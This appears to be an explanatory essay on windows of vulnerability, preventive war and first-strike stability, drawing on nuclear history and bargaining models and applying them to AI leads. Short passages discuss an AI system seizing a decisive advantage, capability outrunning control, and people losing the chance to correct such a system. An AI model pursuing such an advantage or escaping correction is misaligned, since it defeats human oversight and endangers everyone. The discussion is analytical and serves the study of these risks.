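# Temporary decisive advantage in AI: what nuclear strategy says about windows of vulnerability

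## What is a window of vulnerability?

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, so it could have used them against the Soviet Union without facing nuclear retaliation. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own weapon, earlier than almost all predictions (von Hippel, 2024, *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers*).

Strategists use the word "window" for a period in which one side holds a temporary advantage, giving someone a reason to act before it ends. A *window of vulnerability* is a limited period in which an enemy could attack a country with unusually good prospects. For the enemy, the same period is a *window of opportunity*. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in September 1981, remarked that Western analysts were too quick to translate a window of vulnerability into a window of opportunity.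 The complaint is fair, because a country can be exposed for years to a neighbour that has no wish to attack it.

In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, his lecture notes at MIT, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera lists several ways a window can open: faster growth in one state's army or economy, shifts in alliances, and arms races. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted the idea because they expect AGI (AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them) to open similar windows. A state, a company or an AI system might hold a large lead until rivals, defences or reliable controls catch up.

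An AI lead could open a window for each side. The leader's window would run from the day it gains some powerful capability to the day its rivals match it. The rivals' window comes earlier, while they can still stop the leader from gaining that capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) refer to this earlier window in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warning that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". They cite a nuclear precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

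### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "window of vulnerability" comes from an American debate in the late 1970s about Minuteman, a force of about 1,000 nuclear missiles in underground silos. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target. Some American experts argued that these warheads would be accurate enough to destroy the silos by the early 1980s, while the new American missiles meant to restore the balance would not arrive until the middle or end of the decade. The window was the period in between, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). Podvig's work in Soviet archives later showed that the fear was unfounded.

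President Ronald Reagan gave the phrase its widest audience on 2 October 1981, when he announced new bombers, submarines and missiles and told reporters that "a window of vulnerability is opening" (Reagan Library, 1981). A defence official had said that morning that the window would not open until 1984 or 1987, so a reporter asked Reagan when it would open. Reagan replied that the country already faced it in some areas, and named the NATO front in Europe and Soviet strength at sea, neither of which involved missile silos. Time's *Closing a Window, Slowly* kept to the narrower meaning in its account of the decision, describing Soviet missiles that were growing in size and accuracy and would soon make the land-based force vulnerable to a first strike. People have since also used the phrase more loosely, for almost any period of military weakness.

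### Early attacks, first strikes and stability

In a *preventive attack*, the attacker strikes now because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later. Van Evera's examples include Germany's war against Russia in 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. In a *preemptive attack*, the attacker strikes an enemy that seems about to attack. His example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. A government can calm a neighbour that fears an attack this week by pulling its troops back from the border, but this won't calm a neighbour that fears how the balance of power will shift over the next ten years. A closing window creates the second kind of fear.

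A *first strike* is an opening attack meant to destroy the other side's ability to retaliate. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes the best-known first-strike scenario, which Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, worked out in the 1970s. Soviet missiles destroy the American silos while limiting civilian deaths. The president can then surrender or order submarines and bombers to hit Soviet cities, whose residents the Soviet government has already evacuated or sheltered. If he retaliates, he knows that the remaining Soviet missiles will destroy American cities. The chance of surrender was extremely small, but Nitze thought that its mere plausibility would embolden Soviet leaders in every other dispute.

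MIRVs mattered so much in this scenario because they let an attacker destroy more missiles than it used. According to Podvig, a common assumption in American discussions was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400, or 15 percent. At ten warheads apiece, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, or two for each American silo. If each missile carried only one warhead, the same attack would use more missiles than it destroyed.

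A *secure second strike* is a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Submarines at sea are the standard example because they are hard to find. By von Hippel's count, the United States had 656 missiles on 41 submarines around 1967, and an attack on silos could not have destroyed those at sea. The main weakness in the argument that there was a window of vulnerability was that American forces outside the silos could still retaliate. Podvig quotes a 1980 CIA estimate that these forces could destroy more than 70 percent of Soviet economic value on their own.

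*Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose two countries keep all their ten-warhead missiles in silos whose positions everyone knows. Whichever fires first wins, and each knows that the other can see this, so a false alarm might start a war. If both move their missiles to submarines, the reason to hurry disappears. The economist Thomas Schelling called this mutual fear the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Van Evera doubts that it explains much. He finds that it almost never occurs, perhaps because states seldom see themselves as threatening. The idea still had large effects on policy. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* says that Schelling's conception of stability, in which each superpower stays vulnerable to the other, arguably supplied the intellectual basis for the arms agreements of 1972. It adds that Schelling also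 advocated nuclear coercion, and that the United States practised it, which is hard to reconcile with stability.

Crisis stability does not rule out a window of vulnerability. There was a window between 1945 and 1949, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, so there could be no mutual fear of a surprise nuclear attack.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Some advantages might be large enough to stop the window from closing. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, and adds that this depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses permanence in its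 definition, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely.

A decisive advantage, unlike an ordinary lead, is permanent. The American nuclear monopoly was a large advantage, but it was not decisive in this sense because it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs. A temporary lead would become decisive if its holder used it to prevent anyone else from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats it as plausible that AI development will reach a point at which the leader can consolidate its advantage in this way. Whether any real system could make this possible is disputed.

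### Four quantities that describe a window

Windows that look alike can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. The danger depends mostly on how large the advantage is, how long it lasts, how the weaker side can still respond, and what each side knows.

The size of an advantage is what its holder could achieve with it, which can be much less than the gap in weapons suggests. Even when only the United States had the bomb, people inside its government still questioned how much it could achieve with it. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes the Harmon Report of 1949, which critiqued Trojan, an early plan for atomic war.

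How long a window lasts depends first on lead time, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. It also depends on how quickly the leader can act. A six-month lead is of little military use if turning it into weapons takes two years. The same lead time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Suppose some measure of capability doubles once a year. A leader six months ahead then has about 1.4 times the follower's capability. If the measure doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much. This reasoning is behind the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build better ones.

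The weaker side's ability to retaliate can matter more than both the size and the duration of the other side's advantage. By some measures the Soviet Union had an advantage in land-based missiles, but it was very hard to use because American submarines could still retaliate. A smaller advantage would be more dangerous if it prevented retaliation.

Knowledge comes last because it distorts the estimates of everything else. Governments act on their beliefs about a window, and the two sides may disagree about the same one. Van Evera concludes from the historical record that windows are "common in perception, rare in reality". The uncertainty is even greater for AI. Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States might doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival.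 A rival might also expect any such advantage to be temporary. Each doubt weakens the case for attacking early. But a rival without those doubts might attack to prevent an advantage that was never possible.

### Three senses of restraint

*Restraint* is whatever keeps the holder of an advantage from using it, or keeps the advantage from causing harm. It includes rivals' power to retaliate, binding commitments by the holder, and reliable control of the system that provides the advantage. Patell and Guest use the word more narrowly, for a strategy in which the United States would choose not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if its AI made that easy. Under the broader definition, that strategy counts as a binding commitment.

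The threat of retaliation restrains a leading state only while its rival's forces can survive an attack. A new capability can remove that restraint by finding those forces, destroying them faster than anyone can respond, or blocking what they launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports worries, not shared by all analysts, that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defence possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also includes quick attacks by autonomous weapons on command systems. It argues that a state that fears for its deterrent has to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and moves closer to hair-trigger alert. Losing a secure second strike would therefore also mean losing crisis stability, possibly well before anyone could carry out a successful first strike.

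Strategists speak of a *commitment problem* when a bargain collapses because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later. Suppose a government promises publicly that it will never use advanced AI against another country's sovereignty. Today, the fear of losing its reputation might be enough to stop it from breaking that promise, but with a decisive advantage it might have little need of a reputation. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it once it had the advantage, so a rival can learn very little from the promise alone. They add a "type shift" problem, which is that leaders change, and the prospect of dominance may change the aims of those who stay. If the advantage is temporary, the commitment is somewhat easier to keep because it has to hold only until the balance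 moves again.

Control was also a concern with nuclear weapons. Von Hippel notes that American test missiles carry a device that can destroy them if they veer off course, but missiles with nuclear warheads do not, because an enemy might obtain the code that triggers it. Nobody can therefore recall or destroy a nuclear-armed missile launched by mistake. A missile has no aims of its own, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems probably will have them, and that using these systems to build a decisive advantage may therefore be "a fundamentally flawed strategy." Capability outruns control when developers can make a system more powerful faster than they can make it reliably do what they intend. Losing control would also undermine commitments, since a government cannot credibly promise good behaviour from a system it does not control.

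### Who could hold an AI advantage

Only states have held a nuclear advantage, but a company or the AI system itself could also hold an AI advantage. The three forms of restraint affect each kind of holder differently.

Nuclear strategy applies most directly to states, because a state has territory and a population that rivals can threaten with retaliation, and it can sign treaties.

For now, most AI is built by companies, which have neither an army nor a deterrent. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of AI innovation. It compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. The comparison is rough because it leaves out military research, but the gap is very wide. Foreign governments may not see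 these companies as separate from the American state. Patell and Guest note that the US government already buys AI from them for military use, and that Chinese military researchers consistently saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A company's lead could therefore provoke a response against its home country, even if the government there had no say in how the company used it.

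The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made prominent the case in which an AI system itself holds the advantage. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, but he says humans have one advantage: "we get to make the first move". The designers' window of opportunity lasts only as long as they can still correct the system. It is hard to say what retaliation against such a system would mean, or what would bind it to a promise, so people would have to rely almost entirely on control.

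## When does a closing window make attack look rational?

War harms both sides, so two governments could always do better by agreeing to a settlement beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. A government that expects to grow weaker has a motive to attack now. But its rival is still fairly weak and doesn't want a war, so it has a strong reason to offer concessions. A theory of preventive attack has to explain why the rival can't offer enough to prevent the war.

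Fearon finds two sound explanations for war between rational governments. One is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about how good its army was, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even between governments that agree exactly on who is stronger. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that researchers had neglected it. In standard private-information models, a government that knew what its rival would settle for would always concede it, however much that was. But Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

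### The condition for a preventive attack

Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the revenue of a province. One is declining. It would win a war with probability p now, but only with probability q from the next period on. The winner keeps the whole prize for good, and war costs the declining side c per period. Both countries value next period's gains at a fraction d of this period's.

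If the declining side attacks now, it can expect p − c in every period. A payment of 1 in every period is worth 1 + d + d² + …, or 1/(1 − d), so the attack is worth:

(p − c)/(1 − d)

If it waits, the most that the rising side can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising side will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is q − c per period. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

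1 + d(q − c)/(1 − d)

The declining side attacks when the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c)

This is Fearon's condition in different symbols. Take d = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.6, and let the declining side's chance of winning fall to 0.3 in one step. The left side of the inequality is 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33 and the right side is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, so the declining side attacks. War is worth 5 to it, while the terms it can expect from the next period on are worth only 1.8 today. To keep the peace, the rising side would have to hand over the difference of 3.2 now, more than three times the whole prize. It could promise to hand this over in instalments, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise.

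A slower decline leaves room for a deal, because the declining side's position next period is only slightly worse than its position today.

| How the chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | Highest value of p − dq | (1 − d)(1 + c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.11 | War |
| Five steps of 0.06 | 0.114 | 0.11 | War |
| Six steps of 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.11 | Peace |
| Ten steps of 0.03 | 0.087 | 0.11 | Peace |

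If the decline is spread over ten steps, the rising side can prevent a war by giving up 77 percent of the prize in the first period and less later. The total decline is the same in every row, so the speed of the decline matters as well as its size.

The length of a period matters for the same reason. Suppose the periods above are years, and the ten steps now take ten months instead. A payoff loses little value when delayed by only a month, so d rises to about 0.991. The rising side can also hand over only a month's worth of the prize before the balance moves again. The condition becomes 0.035 against 0.010, and the declining side attacks. A government that cares more about the future also fights more readily, because the losses it fears lie in the future.

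As Fearon stresses, the declining side in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by its rival. War can occur even if neither side misreads the other or wants conquest for its own sake. The declining side has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not fall, and it would not need to fight now. Fearon thinks that German fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914, but he does not think that it caused the war by itself.

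The result also holds in Powell's version where the declining side makes the offers and so keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If both are very patient, the declining side attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, is larger than the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a declining side faced with a single fall of 0.3 still attacks, because 0.3 times 0.9 is 0.27, which is more than 0.1. It doesn't attack when faced with a single fall of 0.03, which gives only 0.027. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would save by avoiding war.

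Sometimes the thing two sides are bargaining over is itself a source of power, like the Golan Heights. Each concession then weakens the side that makes it and invites another demand. Powell reports Fearon's finding that this need not lead to war. If each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the weaker side gives way a little at a time and nobody fights. War requires a sudden jump in power, such as control of a mountain pass that makes an invasion much easier. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a jump of about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning guarantees fighting between patient states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, which might bring such a jump.

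### How secure retaliation removes the motive

The cost of war in these examples was small, but nuclear retaliation can make it far larger than the prize. If c is greater than p, war is worth less than zero to the declining side. For example, it is worth −44 if p is 0.6 and c is 5. Conceding the whole prize for ever is worth zero, so the declining side will not attack, however far or fast its chances of winning fall. If c is greater than 1, it will not attack even if it is certain to win. (The inequality above no longer applies, because it assumes that the declining side could still credibly threaten war next period, which requires q to be at least as large as c.)

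Retaliation deters only if the forces that would carry it out are likely enough to survive, though. Suppose retaliation would raise c to 5, but a surprise attack might destroy the retaliatory forces and leave c at 0.1. With the same p, q and d as before, attack is rational again once the declining side believes it has more than about a 92 percent chance of destroying them. A new way of finding submarines could therefore reopen a window that had seemed permanently shut.

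*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that the probability of conflict can rise and then fall as the potential losses from it increase. Larger potential losses make a state more willing to concede, which tempts its rival to make demands. The rival is discouraged from making them only when the potential losses become very large.

Deterrence also costs money every year. Powell shows that a state might attack to escape this expense, even if it could deter its rival for ever. He quotes a 1953 letter to the secretary of state in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into a kind of dictatorship.

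### When striking first is an advantage

A window can also be very short. In a crisis, each side may have an advantage that lasts only until the other side fires.

Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Attacking first is worth 0.55 to either side, so each needs at least 0.55 of the prize to prefer peace. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other to keep to it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

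Powell points out that this is the same commitment problem over a shorter time. A side that waits lets its rival strike first, so its own chance of winning drops from 65 to 35 percent in one step. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) write that it must strike or "permit the advantage to shift to the opponent".

Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first is ever enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had been at peace a month earlier with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more plausibly reduces the number of deals both sides would accept, which makes a bluff or a misjudgement more likely to end in war.

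### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling was interested in a different danger, that two sides with little reason to attack might frighten each other into it. He first analysed it in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). He describes a man who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the man wants to shoot, or that the man thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on.

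Suppose a side loses nothing if peace holds. If it strikes first, it loses *a*, since even a damaged enemy can hit back. If the enemy strikes first, it loses a larger amount, *b*. When the side puts the chance of an enemy attack at *r*, its expected loss from waiting is *rb*, so it strikes if *r* is greater than *a/b*. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) called this threshold the "critical risk".

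If a is 20 and b is 100, a side strikes once it thinks the other side is more than 20 percent likely to attack. If a is 90, the threshold rises to 90 percent. The threshold depends mainly on how well each side's forces would survive an attack. Ellsberg warned that when it is low, even the very ambiguous warnings that any warning system produces from time to time could make an attack look rational. He also noted that extra weapons can increase this danger. American missiles at unprotected sites in Europe would lower the threshold for both countries, because they would add a good deal to an American first strike but little to retaliation, since a surprise attack would destroy most of them.

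A closing window lowers the critical risk further, because the declining side now expects to lose something even if peace holds. Suppose that loss is 10. If a, the loss from striking first, is 20 and b, the loss from being struck first, is 100, the critical risk falls from 20 to 11 percent. If a is 90, it falls only from 90 to 89 percent. Long-term decline is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis when forces are vulnerable.

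Schelling asked whether fear could build on itself between two rational sides, and first concluded that it could not as long as both knew the basic risks. Suppose that East and West will each strike if the chance of the other attacking exceeds 20 percent. The chance of an accidental or irrational attack is 25 percent for East and 10 percent for West. West therefore strikes. East can work this out, so it strikes too, although West's 10 percent chance alone would not have led it to do so. If East's chance had been 19 percent, neither would have attacked deliberately. One side's fear can therefore set off the other's, but the risk does not rise gradually, because a deliberate attack is either certain or does not happen.

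The risk of attack creeps upwards if fear makes a side more likely to attack without deciding to. A nervous man with a gun behaves like this, and so may a government in which officials vote and the majority depends on who is present. Schelling's most important example is a warning system, which can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that grows more afraid will adjust its system to miss fewer attacks, which produces more false alarms. Any of these might set off a "retaliation" against an enemy that has done nothing. The enemy then has more reason to be afraid and adjusts its own system the same way.

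Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 percent plus half the chance it sees of the other side doing so. Both chances settle at 10 percent. If each side adds four-fifths instead of half, the chances rise from 5 to 9, 12 and 15 percent, and would eventually settle at 25. Two sides with a critical risk of 20 percent would attack on purpose once the chances passed that level. If their critical risk were 90 percent, they would end up with a worrying rate of false alarms but no reason to strike.

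Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. Schelling saw little hope of enforcing such an agreement, because neither side can observe how long the other's leaders would wait to be sure. If one side broke the agreement, the other might not find out until the war began.

### An index of first-strike stability

In the late 1980s, analysts at RAND, an American defence research organisation, tried to measure these incentives for the actual American and Soviet arsenals. Glenn Kent and David Thaler presented the full method in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). They called the balance stable when neither superpower thought that the other had a motive to strike first. The method compares how badly a side would fare by striking first with how badly it would fare by striking second. The larger the difference, the stronger the incentive to strike first and the lower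 the stability. If higher scores mean worse outcomes, scores of 90 for striking first and 100 for striking second would indicate a stable balance, while scores of 20 and 100 would indicate an unstable one.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found no undue instability in the forces of the time. It warned that cutting the number of weapons might increase instability, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more. For example, a treaty that removed submarines and kept missiles in silos would leave both arsenals smaller and easier to destroy. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) again found stability robust, but concluded that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, which would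 reduce the retaliation an attacker faced.

These studies considered two superpowers. Canavan, working at Los Alamos, modelled three nuclear powers in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* and found that incentives to strike and to preempt grew as forces got smaller.

A government may have no reason to start a war even when striking first is better than being struck first. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, identified a class of games that stay completely stable despite this advantage. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to it, since it is only one of several interacting factors. For example, suppose either side would lose 20 by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and 10 by backing down. A government that fears an attack does better to back down than to strike, provided that its rival then stops. The rival will stop because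 it has got what it wanted and would lose 20 by attacking.

Powell's article is closer to Schelling's view than Fearon suggests by citing it as a rebuttal. Schelling also found that fear does not build gradually between calculating opponents who know the risks. The spiral of fear he described requires nerves, votes or false alarms. If that is right, the danger in a crisis depends heavily on how each side's warning and command systems work, as well as on what its leaders want.

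### What the models leave out

These calculations assume that a government knows the numbers, but real governments have to guess them, and a wrong guess can be enough to start a war. In the first example, a government that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.3 attacks. If the chance was really going to fall only to 0.58, the left side of the condition would have been 0.078, and there would have been room for a deal. Van Evera found that windows are far more often perceived than real, which suggests that this mistake may be frequent. Fearon also admits that leaders do not seem to learn as his theory would predict. A rational government that met unexpected firmness should sometimes conclude that its rival was stronger than it had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

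The models also treat each country as a single person. Fearon set aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he thought such cases very important in practice. Powell shows how a government's own position can cause a war that is worse for the country than a settlement. Suppose that a country has a 60 percent chance of winning, that war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and that whoever governs afterwards keeps 80 percent of what the country gets. The present government has a 90 percent chance of staying in power after a victory but only a 30 percent chance after a settlement. The best settlement the enemy would accept is then worth about 24 percent of the original prize to the government, and war is worth about 40 percent. The government therefore fights, even though the country as a whole would do better with the settlement.

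Governments are often divided as well. Schelling observed that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies they have finished and how forcefully each adviser argues. A rival trying to estimate r must therefore predict the outcome of an argument that has not happened yet. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but cannot be used to predict which disputes will end in one. On this view, whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

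## How often have states attacked because a window was closing?

States almost never go to war because they believe that an enemy is about to attack them. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980. He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Only three wars, less than 5 percent, qualified: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war against Egypt in 1967.

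Preventive wars seem to be more common, but they are harder to count because almost any government that starts a war can find some trend to worry about. Counts that combine preemptive and preventive wars range from 19 to 33 percent of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, with a best estimate of 29 percent, or about 23 wars. The 11-war gap between the lowest and highest counts comes entirely from different rules for classifying the wars.

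The First World War shows how much these classification decisions matter. Reiter counts it as preemptive, while Van Evera uses Germany's part in it as an example of preventive war. Both have good evidence, because German leaders had worried about Russia's growth for years and then about its mobilisation for a few days.

Researchers who ask why leaders went to war have to rely on what those leaders said and wrote. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) avoids this problem by using a statistical model to predict how powerful each state would become, and from that to estimate how likely it would be to win a future war against another state. The higher this estimated chance was, the more likely the other state was to start a war against it, as the preventive-war argument implies. But these estimates come from a model, and the governments involved may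 have expected something quite different.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state building its first nuclear weapon is about to become much stronger, and its enemies can often see this coming. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Attacks and plans were more likely between states with a history of violent conflict. The estimated effect is almost three times its standard error, and other researchers got the same result in 2020 when they reran the original data and code. Their rerun confirms the calculation but doesn't test how Fuhrmann and Kreps chose and classified their cases.

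Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the risk of military retaliation nor the risk of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. This is surprising, because leaders often gave these as their reasons for holding back. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared the world would condemn a raid on Pakistan. Both findings may be right, because the data set includes attacks that governments only considered, and these risks may stop a government from carrying out an attack without stopping it from considering one.

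Many of the attacks Fuhrmann lists took place in wars that had already begun for other reasons. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway several times from 1942, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an Iranian reactor in the 1980s. The episodes below are better evidence about closing windows, because in each a government had to decide whether to start the fighting.

| Period | Possible attacker and target | What happened |
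|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | United States, Soviet Union | Some officials called for an attack; the government refused |
| 1963–64 | United States, China | The government considered several kinds of attack and made none |
| 1967 | Egypt, Israel | Egypt planned to destroy the Dimona reactor but did not try |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | The Soviet government considered an attack and did not make one |
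| 1970s | Soviet Union, South Africa | The Soviet government asked for American help and did not get it |
| 1981 | Israel, Iraq | Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor |
| 1982–87 | India, Pakistan | Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but it never took place |
| 1994 | United States, North Korea | The two governments reached an agreement |
| 2007 | Israel, Syria | Israel destroyed a reactor |
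| 2025 | Israel and the United States, Iran | They bombed Iran's enrichment plants |

Three of these ten episodes ended in an attack, and Israel took part in all three. Before the 2007 attack, Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush was sure the air force could destroy it, but he refused because he expected bombing a country without warning to have severe political consequences.

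The list leaves out every case in which nobody considered an attack. Fuhrmann points out that Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb. The two countries had poor relations but had never fought a major war against each other. He also notes that nobody attacked a democracy's nuclear programme before the country had a bomb, although Britain, France and India all built one.

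### Do states jump through windows?

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states usually attack because a window is closing. Examples that support him are easy to find. Germany's best chance to fight Russia came in 1905, when Japan had just defeated the Russian army and revolution had broken out in Russia. Germany did not attack then, but went to war nine years later, after Russia had largely recovered.

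Van Evera thinks windows are more dangerous than this. He argues that a state that expects to decline takes greater risks and gives diplomacy less time, so a window can help cause a war even if nobody planned one. In *The Origins of Major War*, Dale Copeland (2000) goes further and argues that decline is the main cause of wars among great powers. In his theory, such wars typically begin when the strongest military power expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse by other means. If there are several great powers, it must be clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one. Weaker states usually have to accept their decline.

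The political scientist Jack Levy writes that in this kind of explanation the particular disputes between the two sides are secondary and "the primary issue is power". On this view, the dispute over Serbia in 1914 mattered mainly because it provided an occasion for war.

Lebow and Copeland disagree less than they appear to, because they are asking about different proportions. Lebow asks what share of windows lead to war, while Copeland asks what share of major wars begin in a window. Suppose there are 100 windows and five major wars, four of which begin in separate windows. Then 80 percent of the wars begin in a window, but only 4 percent of the windows lead to war. Windows would therefore look very dangerous to someone who studied only the wars and mostly harmless to someone who studied only the windows.

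### Germany in 1914

Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia could bring its large army to the border. Russia was making this harder by enlarging its army and building railways with French loans. German generals expected Russia to finish by about 1917, after which the plan might no longer work.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, argued for war "the sooner the better" at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany should fight while it still had a fair chance of winning, but Jagow did not agree to seek a war. Moltke's argument therefore failed at least twice when there was no crisis.

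The German generals' argument for fighting early carried more weight after a Serbian nationalist killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia. He hoped Russia would stay out, which would have given Germany and its ally a diplomatic victory. But he accepted the risk of a larger war, partly because the generals had told him that Germany could win one now and might not be able to in a few years. He later conceded that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

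Historians still disagree about whether the German government wanted a European war or gambled that it could avoid one. Some of the most quoted evidence is weak, since Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke only after the war. The evidence does support the claim that the window made Bethmann Hollweg more willing to take a risk once a crisis had begun, but it does not show that Germany would have attacked in 1914 without the crisis.

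### Japan in 1941

Japan is a clearer case, because its leaders discussed the timing in detail and the decline they feared was real. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied the south of French Indochina. The United States froze Japanese assets in response, which soon cut off most of Japan's oil. The navy had about two years' reserves, or less if it had to fight.

The naval balance was also about to shift against Japan. In 1940 the American Congress had ordered an enormous number of new warships. Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one in late 1941, but would be only 50 percent as strong in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told a conference on 5 November that the armed forces would run out of oil within two years, and that Japan would become a third-class country if it did nothing.

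The Japanese government considered a settlement with the United States, but the Americans wanted Japan to leave China, which the army refused to do after four years of war there. The government also considered waiting, but that would have used up its oil. It planned instead to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, build a line of defences across the Pacific and hope that the Americans would prefer a settlement to a long war. Several leaders doubted that Japan could win if the Americans kept fighting.

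The oil embargo was supposed to restrain Japan, but it pushed Japan toward war because Japan would grow weaker the longer it waited. The window also depended on Japan's aims, since a government willing to give up its conquests in China could have had its oil back. Fear of decline therefore explains when Japan attacked better than why it was in conflict with the United States.

### The American lead over the Soviet Union

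For several years after the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, the Soviet Union could have managed only a small attack on American territory. Some American officials wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the air force suspended Orvil Anderson, the general in charge of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet nuclear bases in a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

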